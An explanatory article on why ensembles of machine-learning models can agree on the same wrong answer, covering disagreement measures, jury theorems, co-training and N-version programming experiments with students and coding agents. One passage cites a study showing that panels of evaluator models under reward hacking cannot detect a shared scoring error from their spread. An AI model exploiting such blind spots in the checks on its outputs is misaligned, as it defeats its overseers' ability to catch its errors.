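# When every model in an ensemble agrees on the same wrong answer

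## What is an ensemble, and what does its disagreement measure?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that perform the same task. Averaging the members' answers or taking a vote among them usually produces fewer errors than a single model makes, because mistakes that differ between members tend to cancel. Disagreement between members can also help detect errors. When two members give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, which is a reason to send the input to a person or a stronger check. If every member gives the same wrong answer, called a unanimous error, the output looks exactly like a unanimous correct answer.

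### Training, and why no two runs end alike

Suppose a network is trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, using images labeled with the right class. Its many adjustable weights determine how it turns an image's pixels into ten probabilities that sum to one. The weights start out random. At each training step, the algorithm runs a small batch of images through the network, computes a loss (usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the data, the network gives high probability to the training labels and, if training goes well, to the correct labels of new images. Many different settings of the weights achieve this.

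Which of them a run reaches depends on chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Many training recipes also flip or crop images at random, and arithmetic on a graphics processor varies slightly from run to run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied these sources one at a time. They trained 700 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. The copies were right on about 90% of the test images, and two copies disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7% of them, whichever source had varied. Changing a single starting weight by one bit, the smallest step the computer can represent, produced nearly as much variation as everything else combined.

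Those figures also show that models in an ensemble can be wrong on the same images more often than independent errors would predict. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of images would disagree on 20% of them if their errors never fell on the same image. These disagreed on about half that many, so both must have been wrong on at least 4.6% of the images, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

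Even so, separate runs do end in different places. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared snapshots from one training run with the final networks from runs with different random starts. The snapshots made similar predictions even when their weights had moved far apart. Networks from different starts reached similar accuracy but differed much more in which images they got wrong. Ordinary testing can also miss these differences. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), models that scored equally well on held-out data behaved differently on stress tests only because of their random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a run.

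### Ways to build an ensemble

Ensemble builders differ in how much of the training process they vary to make the members different. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) orders the options from a new random start, through different training settings, architectures and training objectives, to different datasets.

The deep ensemble is the usual form of ensemble for neural networks. It goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). The method trains several networks of the same design on the same full dataset, each with its own random initial weights and its own shuffling of the examples, then averages their predicted probabilities. The paper recommends five networks. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, one network's first choice was wrong on 22.2% of images. Five networks reduced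 the error to 19.1% and ten to 18.7%, so most of the gain came from the first five.

An older method, bagging, trains each member on its own sample of the data. Each sample is the same size as the dataset and is drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others never. On average, a sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging suits decision trees, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their neural networks worse because each network trained on fewer distinct examples.

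Members of a language model ensemble can differ in their pretraining or only in their fine-tuning. Pretraining on a very large body of text comes first and takes the most compute, and fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples then fits the model to a task. Fine-tuning one pretrained model five times takes little compute, but the resulting members are similar. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that their weights barely move from the common starting point and that combining them tends to bring only a marginal gain. For tasks with few labelled examples, *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) obtained better ensembles by varying the pretraining than by varying the fine-tuning.

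*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much a shared pretraining run determines. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each training example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When they fine-tuned seven of the models fourteen times each, the fine-tuning seed caused much less variation than the pretraining seed, except in models near the threshold between generalising and not. The members of an ensemble fine-tuned from one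 pretrained model would therefore have generalised about equally well or badly, depending on that model's pretraining seed. The setting is small and artificial, and the fourteen-seed test covers only seven models, but the result agrees with the older work on real tasks.

Models can be pretrained separately on the same data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the random initialization or only the data order gave most of the benefit of ensembling separately pretrained models.

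An ensemble can also combine models from different companies. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), for example, uses a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, in which each model solves a problem once without seeing the others' work. These models differ in data, design and training, but the evidence that their errors differ accordingly is mixed. Among the 17 vision-language models in *Hidden Clones* (2026), the error correlation (the degree to which models are wrong on the same questions more often than their accuracies alone would produce) averaged 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 across families. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. That two models come from different developers is therefore at best weak evidence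 that they will fail on different inputs.

### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the vote split. Liu defines agreement as the share of members that give the most common answer, so five out of five is full agreement and three out of five is a split. Pairwise disagreement is the fraction of inputs on which two members answer differently, averaged over all pairs. Vote entropy summarizes the full vote count as −Σ (n(c)/M) log (n(c)/M), where n(c) is the number of the M members that vote for class c and the sum runs over the classes that receive votes. It is zero when all members vote alike.

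Where members produce a number instead of a class, such as a price or a quality score, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance of their scores, the average squared distance from the mean score. Variance cannot detect an error that all members share. Each member's score can be written as sₘ = t + b + eₘ, where t is the true value, b is the shared error and eₘ is the member's own error. Subtracting the mean score removes t and b and leaves eₘ − ē, where ē is the average of the members' own errors, so the variance is the same regardless of the size of b. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives this for panels of models that score another model's outputs and concludes that scores and their spread cannot identify a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

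Mutual information uses the members' full probabilities. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: zero when one class has all the probability, and one bit when two classes have half each. With p̄ as the average of the members' probabilities pₘ, the measure is

MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ),

the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of such methods, describe the standard reading. The first term is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members stands for ambiguity in the input itself, and the difference between the two stands for what the models have not learned. The measure of disagreement in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' paper, which sums each member's divergence from the average, is the same quantity multiplied by the number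 of members.

Three cases with two classes, A and B, show what the formula registers. Entropies are in bits.

| Members' probabilities for class A | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

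When all members give identical probabilities, their average equals each of them, and the subtraction gives zero. If the right answer in the last row is B, every figure in the row stays the same, because the formulas only compare members with one another and don't use the right answer. In practice members rarely match exactly, so a unanimous error may leave a small positive value, but that value doesn't distinguish it from a unanimous correct answer with a similarly small spread.

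Other measures exist (Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2003 study by Kuncheva and Whitaker that compared ten), and they differ mostly in how they treat partial disagreement. For instance, mutual information can stay low when members spread their probabilities widely but differently. A better formula fixes problems like that, but it doesn't help with the case in the last row of the table.

### Ten inputs, four outcomes

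Suppose the five members of an ensemble read handwritten digits, and we flag any digit on which they don't all agree. The digits and answers below are invented.

| Input | True digit | Answers of the five members | Majority | Outcome | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | agreed and right | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | agreed and right | no |
| 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | agreed and right | no |
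| 4 | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | agreed and right | no |
| 5 | 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | agreed and right | no |
| 6 | 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | **agreed and wrong** | **no: error missed** |
| 7 | 8 | 8, 8, 3, 8, 8 | 8 | split, majority right | yes: false alarm |
| 8 | 2 | 2, 7, 2, 2, 7 | 2 | split, majority right | yes: false alarm |
| 9 | 5 | 3, 5, 5, 3, 3 | 3 | split, majority wrong | yes: error caught |
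| 10 | 4 | 9, 9, 6, 9, 9 | 9 | split, majority wrong | yes: error caught |

The majority is wrong on inputs 6, 9 and 10, and the flag catches 9 and 10. Every member is wrong on input 10, but it is flagged because one member gives a different wrong answer from the others. Input 6 is the only unanimous error, so the shared-error floor, the fraction of all inputs on which no rule based on disagreement can help, is one in ten. If a person takes over the four flagged inputs, the ensemble answers the other six and gets one wrong, so its error rate falls from 30% to about 17%. A stricter setting of this flag can't lower the rate further, because the members agree completely on those six.

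Pairs of members can be scored in the same way. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines wrong agreement as the share of pairwise comparisons in which both members give the same wrong answer, and wrong disagreement as the share in which they give different wrong answers. Ten inputs and ten pairs make 100 comparisons, of which 20 are wrong agreements and 4 are wrong disagreements. Two randomly chosen members are therefore both wrong on the same input 24% of the time, which is called the joint error. Each member is wrong on about 32% of inputs, so if their errors were independent, two members would both be wrong on only about 10%.

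Real systems can look much like the toy example. On three sets of medical exam questions in *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on 55 to 59% of the questions, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), a two-agent triage system made 17,000 errors on held-out cases, and the agents had agreed in 57.2% of them. Two agents are a weak test of unanimity, since a third might have dissented on some of those cases. The share of errors that disagreement can flag depends on the models' accuracy and how often they are wrong together.

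### Two meanings of "confident"

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define a single model's confidence as the highest probability in its output, and a model can put 95% on a wrong class. For an ensemble, people often call an answer confident when the members show no spread. Some rows in the table of probabilities above meet one definition but not the other. In the top row, every member is almost certain, but they disagree on the answer. The members in the middle row agree perfectly, though each gives its answer only a 60% chance.

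Averaging the models' probabilities and then taking the highest average combines the two meanings. Both of those rows come out at about 0.60, and the last row at 0.99. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used their ensembles this way. They trained networks on handwritten digits, tested them on a mixture of digits and letters, and kept only the inputs on which the averaged confidence passed a threshold. Accuracy on those inputs stayed much higher than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation and imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network.

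The same paper also contains an early example of a unanimous error. Each network had ten outputs, one for each digit, so it had no correct option for a letter. The hope was that the ensemble members would disagree when shown letters, and on most letters they did. They agreed most strongly on the letter I and some forms of J, which resemble the digit 1. Each of the five members had learned that an upright stroke is a 1, which works well for digits, so they all gave the same wrong answer for these letters.

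### Where unanimous errors come from

- **Misleading features.** The training data may contain a spurious feature, a property that goes with the right answer there without making it right, and members that learn from the same data can all come to rely on it.
- **Altered inputs.** An attacker can change an input slightly so that it fools one model, and the altered input often fools other models too, an effect that researchers call transfer.
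- **Unfamiliar inputs.** An input may lie so far outside the training data that every member extends the same learned pattern to a case it does not fit, as with the letter I.
- **Wrong labels.** The labels themselves may be wrong in a way that follows a pattern, so that each member learns the mistake as if it were the rule.

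## When does agreement show that an answer is right?

Unanimity proves that an answer is right when the ensemble contains every rule that fits the training data and the true rule is among them. Five trained networks include only a small fraction of those rules, so their agreement is only evidence, and its strength depends on how independent their errors are.

### When the ensemble contains every rule that fits

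In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied selective prediction, in which a classifier answers some inputs and declines the others. They asked what fraction of inputs, called the coverage, a classifier could answer if every answer had to be guaranteed correct.

In their setting, the learner starts with a fixed set F of candidate rules, each of which gives every possible input one of two labels. One of these rules, f*, always gives the true label, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. The training labels contain no mistakes. The rules in F that label every training example correctly make up the version space, and the learner answers an input only if all of them give it the same label. Such a learner is never wrong, and the proof is short:

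1. The true rule f* labels every training example correctly, so it belongs to the version space.
2. If all the rules in the version space give an input the same label, then f* gives it that label too.
3. The label that f* gives is the true one.

The argument uses no probabilities and applies to each input separately, so it holds even for inputs unlike the training data, as long as f* still gives their true label.

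A learner that answers only when all the rules in its version space agree answers as many inputs as it can without risking an error. When two of the rules differ on an input, either could be the true one, since both fit every training example, so any answer might be wrong.

The price of certainty is coverage. For a finite set of rules and m training examples drawn from the same source as the new inputs, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

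coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |F| is the number of rules. With 100 rules and 10,000 examples, the learner answers at least 99.3% of inputs, with 95% confidence, and makes no errors on them.

For infinite sets of rules, the coverage can fall to zero. The paper's example uses straight lines that divide a plane into two classes, with all inputs lying on two arcs that bulge toward each other. Between any two neighbouring training points, the arc extends slightly beyond the straight segment joining them, and some line that fits the data cuts off that part of the arc. Every new input lies on such a part, so the learner must decline all of them, however many examples it has seen. This is a worst case, but the same learner has guaranteed coverage when inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

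El-Yaniv and Wiener also show how to run this strategy for straight-line rules without listing them all, which would be impossible. The learner adds the new input to the training set twice, once with each label, and checks each time whether some line still fits all the data. If a line fits in both cases, the learner declines to answer. This procedure searches for a dissenting rule, whereas a deep ensemble finds one only if one of its few members happens to dissent.

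### Three ways the proof fails

An invented case shows what each condition does. Suppose a rule calls a measurement positive if it is at or above some threshold. The training data contain a negative example at 3 and a positive one at 7, so every threshold above 3 and up to 7 fits. These thresholds, which make up the version space, all give the same answer for inputs up to 3 and from 7 upward, but disagree in between. In each row of the table, one condition fails.

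| Broken condition | Thresholds in the ensemble | True rule | Unanimous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few similar members stand in for the whole version space | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | positive from 6.5 up | an input at 6: all answer positive |
| A training example at 4 has the wrong label, positive | all above 3 and up to 4 | positive from 6.5 up | an input at 6: all answer positive |
| The true rule is not in the set | all above 3 and up to 7 | positive from 6.5 to 9 only | an input at 10: all answer positive |

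In the last two rows, the ensemble contains every threshold that fits the data and is still wrong. Adding members can help only in the first row, and only if they differ in the right way. A training method that is biased toward a threshold midway between the two classes will produce one close to 5 on every run.

An ensemble can also miss a dissenting rule by chance. Suppose training picks each member independently at random from the rules that fit the training data, and 90% of those picks would give an input the same wrong label. Five members then all give the wrong label 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If 99% of the picks would give that label, a hundred members all give it 37% of the time.

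### Independent votes

The other classic argument for trusting agreement doesn't need the full set of rules. Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, concerns N voters who answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. For odd N, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than N/2,

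where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. With p = 0.7, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time and a majority of eleven 92.2%. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give a simple upper bound on the majority's error when p is above one half, exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For 101 such voters it comes to about 0.03%. If p is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority more reliably wrong.

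Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If all N voters agree, the probability that they are right is pᴺ / (pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ). For five voters with p = 0.7, this is 98.6%. Each further agreeing voter multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), which is 2.33 in this example.

Now let every pair of voters have error correlation r. Each vote, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance σ². The variance of the average of N votes is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, because each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rσ² to the sum. Independent votes would give σ²/N. The correlated group therefore has the same variance as an independent group of size

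N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

which is the effective number of voters. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/r. At r = 0.5, five voters count as 1.67 and a hundred as 1.98, and no number of them reaches two. The correlation of 0.53 between vision-language models from different families, mentioned earlier, would put the limit at 1.9.

### Why independent draws still fail together

Correlation doesn't require the voters to influence one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič consider several answers drawn separately from one language model. Given the question, the draws are independent, but some questions are harder for the model than others. If the model answers question k correctly with probability p_k, and the average over questions is p̄, the error correlation between two draws is

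r = Var(p_k) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and a 10% chance on the other 20%. Its average accuracy is 74%, and r is 0.53. If five draws agree, they have an 80% chance of being right, whereas assuming independence would give 99.5%. The draws are unanimous and right on 47.2% of questions, and unanimous and wrong on 11.8%. If thirty or three hundred draws agreed, the chance would still be 80%. The model usually gives the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, and more draws only make it clearer which answer is its usual one.

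The same limit applies to voting. As the number of draws grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, with up to 30 draws per question. The probability that at least one draw was right rose by 5 to 20 percentage points, but voting captured almost none of that gain. Their formula predicted the accuracy of the vote to within half a percentage point on average. The models were small and the prompt asked for the answer before any reasoning, so the accuracies are weak evidence about current systems.

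The same paper covers questions with numerical answers, such as rough estimates in physics or geography, and takes the geometric mean as the group's answer. On a logarithmic scale, the expected squared error is the average squared bias per question plus the random part divided by N. The bias made up about 87% of the total, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. Some reference answers in the test set are implausible, which makes the correlation between models look higher than it is.

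### Two views of the same input

Errors might be independent if each classifier saw different evidence. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed co-training, in which two classifiers learn the same labels from two separate parts of each input, called views. To decide whether a name in a text refers to a person, an organization or a place, for instance, one classifier reads only the name and the other only the words around it. Co-training's central assumption is that the views are independent given the label, which here means that once we know the name refers to a person, the name itself gives no further information about the surrounding words.

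Blum and Mitchell used the assumption that two views of an example are independent given its label to show that a weak classifier on one view can label training examples for the other. Among examples with the same true label, the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the second view, so they act like random noise, which a suitable learning algorithm can tolerate.

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) uses the same assumption to bound a classifier's error by how often it disagrees with a second classifier. Let d be the fraction of the inputs the second classifier puts in a given class that the first puts in another class. If d is below one half for every class, and there is enough unlabelled data to make sampling error negligible, the first classifier's error rate on a class is at most d/(1 − 2d). For example, if d is 5% for every class, the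 error rate is at most 5.6%. The bound holds because only the label connects the two views, so classifiers that agree this often must both be tracking it.

The guarantee has two limits that unlabelled data can't remove. First, two classifiers can agree perfectly while both call every person a place and every place a person. The bound therefore holds only up to a renaming of the classes, and a small number of labelled examples are needed to match names to classes. Second, the independence assumption is hard to meet. Dasgupta and colleagues write that it is at best approximately true in practice. Members of an ordinary ensemble don't meet it at all, because they all read the same input. For example, the digit readers agreed that the letter I was a 1, and that agreement didn't come from its true label.

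### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have relied on agreement between separately written computer programs since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Some systems only check whether the programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. In a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

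Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it produced 241 true-or-false values along the way. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

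Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from the published failure rates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with at least two failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

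The pooled count understates how closely some pairs' failures matched. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would most likely never have failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson's tables show that version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle at one of them. That angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer covered only one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson blamed neither fault on the specification, which an earlier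 experiment had helped to correct. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, which also produces the correlation in Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula.

At least 19 of the 27 programs were right on each input, so comparing all 27 outputs would have revealed every failure found by checking against the reference program. Knight and Leveson concede that this check would have missed a fault common to all 27 versions and the reference program, though they think such a fault very unlikely. The danger is that a small group of programs can all be wrong together, and real systems could afford only two or three versions.

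### The dispute

The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the student programmers had worked without a proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that their own experiments had come out differently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that the UCLA specifications had prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. They added that no one at UCLA had published a statistical test of independence. A NASA-led group that included Kelly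 later ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

Joseph objected that a vote produces a wrong output only if the failing versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure. They replied that a system that produces no output has also failed, which is fair for an aircraft. But the objection matters more when disagreement is used as a warning, because two programs that fail with different outputs still give that warning. The 1,255 cases are joint failures, and an unknown share of them would have shown up as disagreement.

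Neither side's evidence shows that voting is useless. According to the reply, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for groups of three, about a seventeenfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the published failure rates would imply roughly one failure in a million for groups of three. The real groups failed nearly 40 times as often.

Independence is also hard to establish by testing. Knight and Leveson cite the American aviation regulator's standard for critical systems, which in practice allows at most one failure in a billion hours of operation. A single program would take about 114,000 years to run that long. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments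 for it are too weak for engineers to take it as an axiom.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 language models and asked each combination for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

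Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. Two of the launch conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. That circle is too large when the triangle has an obtuse angle, because the smallest enclosing circle then has the longest side as its diameter. Using different languages and tools did not prevent programs from failing together. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

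Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Much of that improvement came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times, more than half of the programs' total failures. The 5,452 groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none failed more than 419 times. In each of the three languages, at least two programs had also failed together on 419 inputs. Voting had removed nearly all the faults found in only one program, but not the one fault that many programs shared.

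## What share of errors can disagreement reveal?

If two members give different answers to a question with two possible answers, exactly one is wrong. If they agree, they are either both right or both wrong.

| Outcome for the pair | Do they disagree? | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | no | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | yes | 1 |
| Both wrong | no | 2 |

Let d be the disagreement, the fraction of inputs on which two randomly drawn members differ, and let e be the joint error, the fraction on which both are wrong. A pair then gives d + 2e wrong answers per input on average. Each member accounts for half of them, so the members' mean error rate, w, is

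w = e + d/2.

*Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) credits this identity to earlier work by Lacasse and colleagues. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) notes that disagreement doesn't depend on the true labels. We can therefore estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but we need labels to measure w or e.

If two members are each wrong on 10% of inputs and disagree on 8%, both are wrong on 6%. Disagreement then reveals four of every ten errors that one member makes, and the other member is also wrong on the remaining six. If their errors were independent, the members would disagree on 18% of inputs and both be wrong on 1%, so disagreement would reveal nine of every ten errors that one member makes.

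Randomly drawn members can't do better than that on average. Let w(x) be the fraction of members that are wrong on input x, a quantity also used in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026). Its average over all inputs is w. Two members drawn independently are both wrong on x with probability w(x)², so the joint error e is the average of w(x)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so e is at least w² and d is at most 2w(1 − w), the limit that Germain and colleagues prove. This limit applies when the draw can pick the same member twice. In a small ensemble, two distinct members can slightly exceed it if their mistakes overlap less than chance would predict. The gap between e and w² is the variance of w(x) across inputs. Dividing it by w(1 − w), as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula, gives an error correlation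 of 0.56 in the example.

Disagreement alone sets a lower limit on the error rate but no useful upper limit. If two members disagree on 8% of inputs, they are wrong on at least 4.2%, the smaller solution of 2w(1 − w) = 0.08 for the error rate w. They could be wrong on half of the inputs, or on as many as 95.8%, because swapping the right and wrong labels on every input leaves the disagreement rate unchanged.

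With more than two possible answers, two wrong members can also disagree. The identity becomes

w = d/2 + (rate of identical wrong answers) + ½ (rate of different wrong answers).

The three terms for the ten handwritten digits in the first section are 10%, 20% and 2%, which add up to the members' error rate of 32%. So w − d/2 is an upper limit on how often two members give the same wrong answer and a lower limit on how often both are wrong.

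Germain and colleagues use the same two quantities to bound the error of a majority vote. If w is below one half, the vote's error is at most

1 − (1 − 2w)² / (1 − 2d).

With 10% error and 18% disagreement, the bound is zero, because a very large group of independent voters outvotes every mistake. With 8% disagreement, the bound is 23.8%, which is worse than the 20% given by a simpler guarantee that the vote errs at most twice as often as its members. Viallard and colleagues note that the bound improves on the simpler guarantee only when members disagree at least as often as they err.

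### Networks that disagree as often as they err

Trained networks are often close to that boundary. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers and compared each pair's disagreement rate with the error rate of a single network. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported in 2020 that the two rates nearly match when each network trains on its own dataset. Jiang and colleagues found that the rates also match, a little less closely, when the networks share a dataset and differ only in their random choices. The disagreement rate could have been anything from zero, if both networks made the same mistakes, to twice the error rate, if their mistakes never coincided.

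The table gives their averages over 100 copies of an 18-layer network, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

In a task with two answers, the identity becomes e = w/2 when d = w. Half of each member's error is then joint, and disagreement with a second run can reveal only the other half. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the identity gives only a lower bound on joint error there. For networks with different starting weights, that bound is 33.7 − 30.7/2, or about 18.3, so at least 54% of one network's errors fell on images that the other also got wrong.

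Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine a very large number of training runs. The ensemble is calibrated, in their sense, if a class is right a fraction q of the time among the inputs on which a fraction q of the runs choose it. The proof for two classes, A and B, is short:

1. Take all inputs on which a fraction q of the runs choose A. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q).
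2. By calibration, A is right on a fraction q of these inputs. A run errs there with probability 1 − q.
3. B is right on the remaining fraction, 1 − q, and a run errs there with probability q.
4. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which equals the disagreement.

The equality holds for every q, so it holds over all inputs together. Jiang and colleagues also prove that when the ensemble is imperfectly calibrated, d and w differ by at most a measure of its calibration error.

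When q is 1, every run chooses A, and calibration requires that A always be right. A perfectly calibrated ensemble of unlimited size therefore makes no unanimous errors. The proof covers only ensembles without the errors that disagreement can't reveal.

The disagreement rate can also match the error rate by cancellation. Suppose every run is wrong on the same 2% of inputs, and a quarter of the runs are wrong on each input in another 16%. Each run then errs on 6% of inputs on average (2% + 4%). Two runs never disagree on the 2%, but they disagree 37.5% of the time on the 16%, which also makes 6%. The rates match exactly even though a third of each run's errors would never show up as disagreement, however many runs were added. Nakkiran and Bansal found a similar pattern in trained networks, where many inputs had more disagreement than error, many others had more error than disagreement, and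 the differences roughly balanced.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the explanation is close to circular. The average disagreement is the error rate the ensemble would have if the runs' vote shares were the true class probabilities. Calibration requires vote shares to match true frequencies, so the equality between disagreement and error follows almost directly. They also object that, in practice, checking calibration on new data requires labels for that data, which defeats the purpose of estimating error without labels. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. One could check calibration once and assume it holds on other data, but Kirsch and Gal found that ensembles are worse calibrated where their members disagree more, even on data like the training data.

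Jiang and colleagues got mixed results on unfamiliar data when they trained networks on one style of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of styles, but not when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Disagreement is a good estimate of the overall error rate on familiar kinds of images, but it doesn't identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

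### What adding members can find

When two members agree on a wrong answer, a third or tenth member may answer differently. Let q(x) now be the fraction of all possible training runs that give one particular wrong answer to input x. As in the previous section, M independent runs all give that answer with probability q(x)ᴹ.

| Share of runs giving the same wrong answer | All 5 members give it | All 20 give it | All 100 give it | Members needed for a 95% chance of a dissent |
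|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | about 0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

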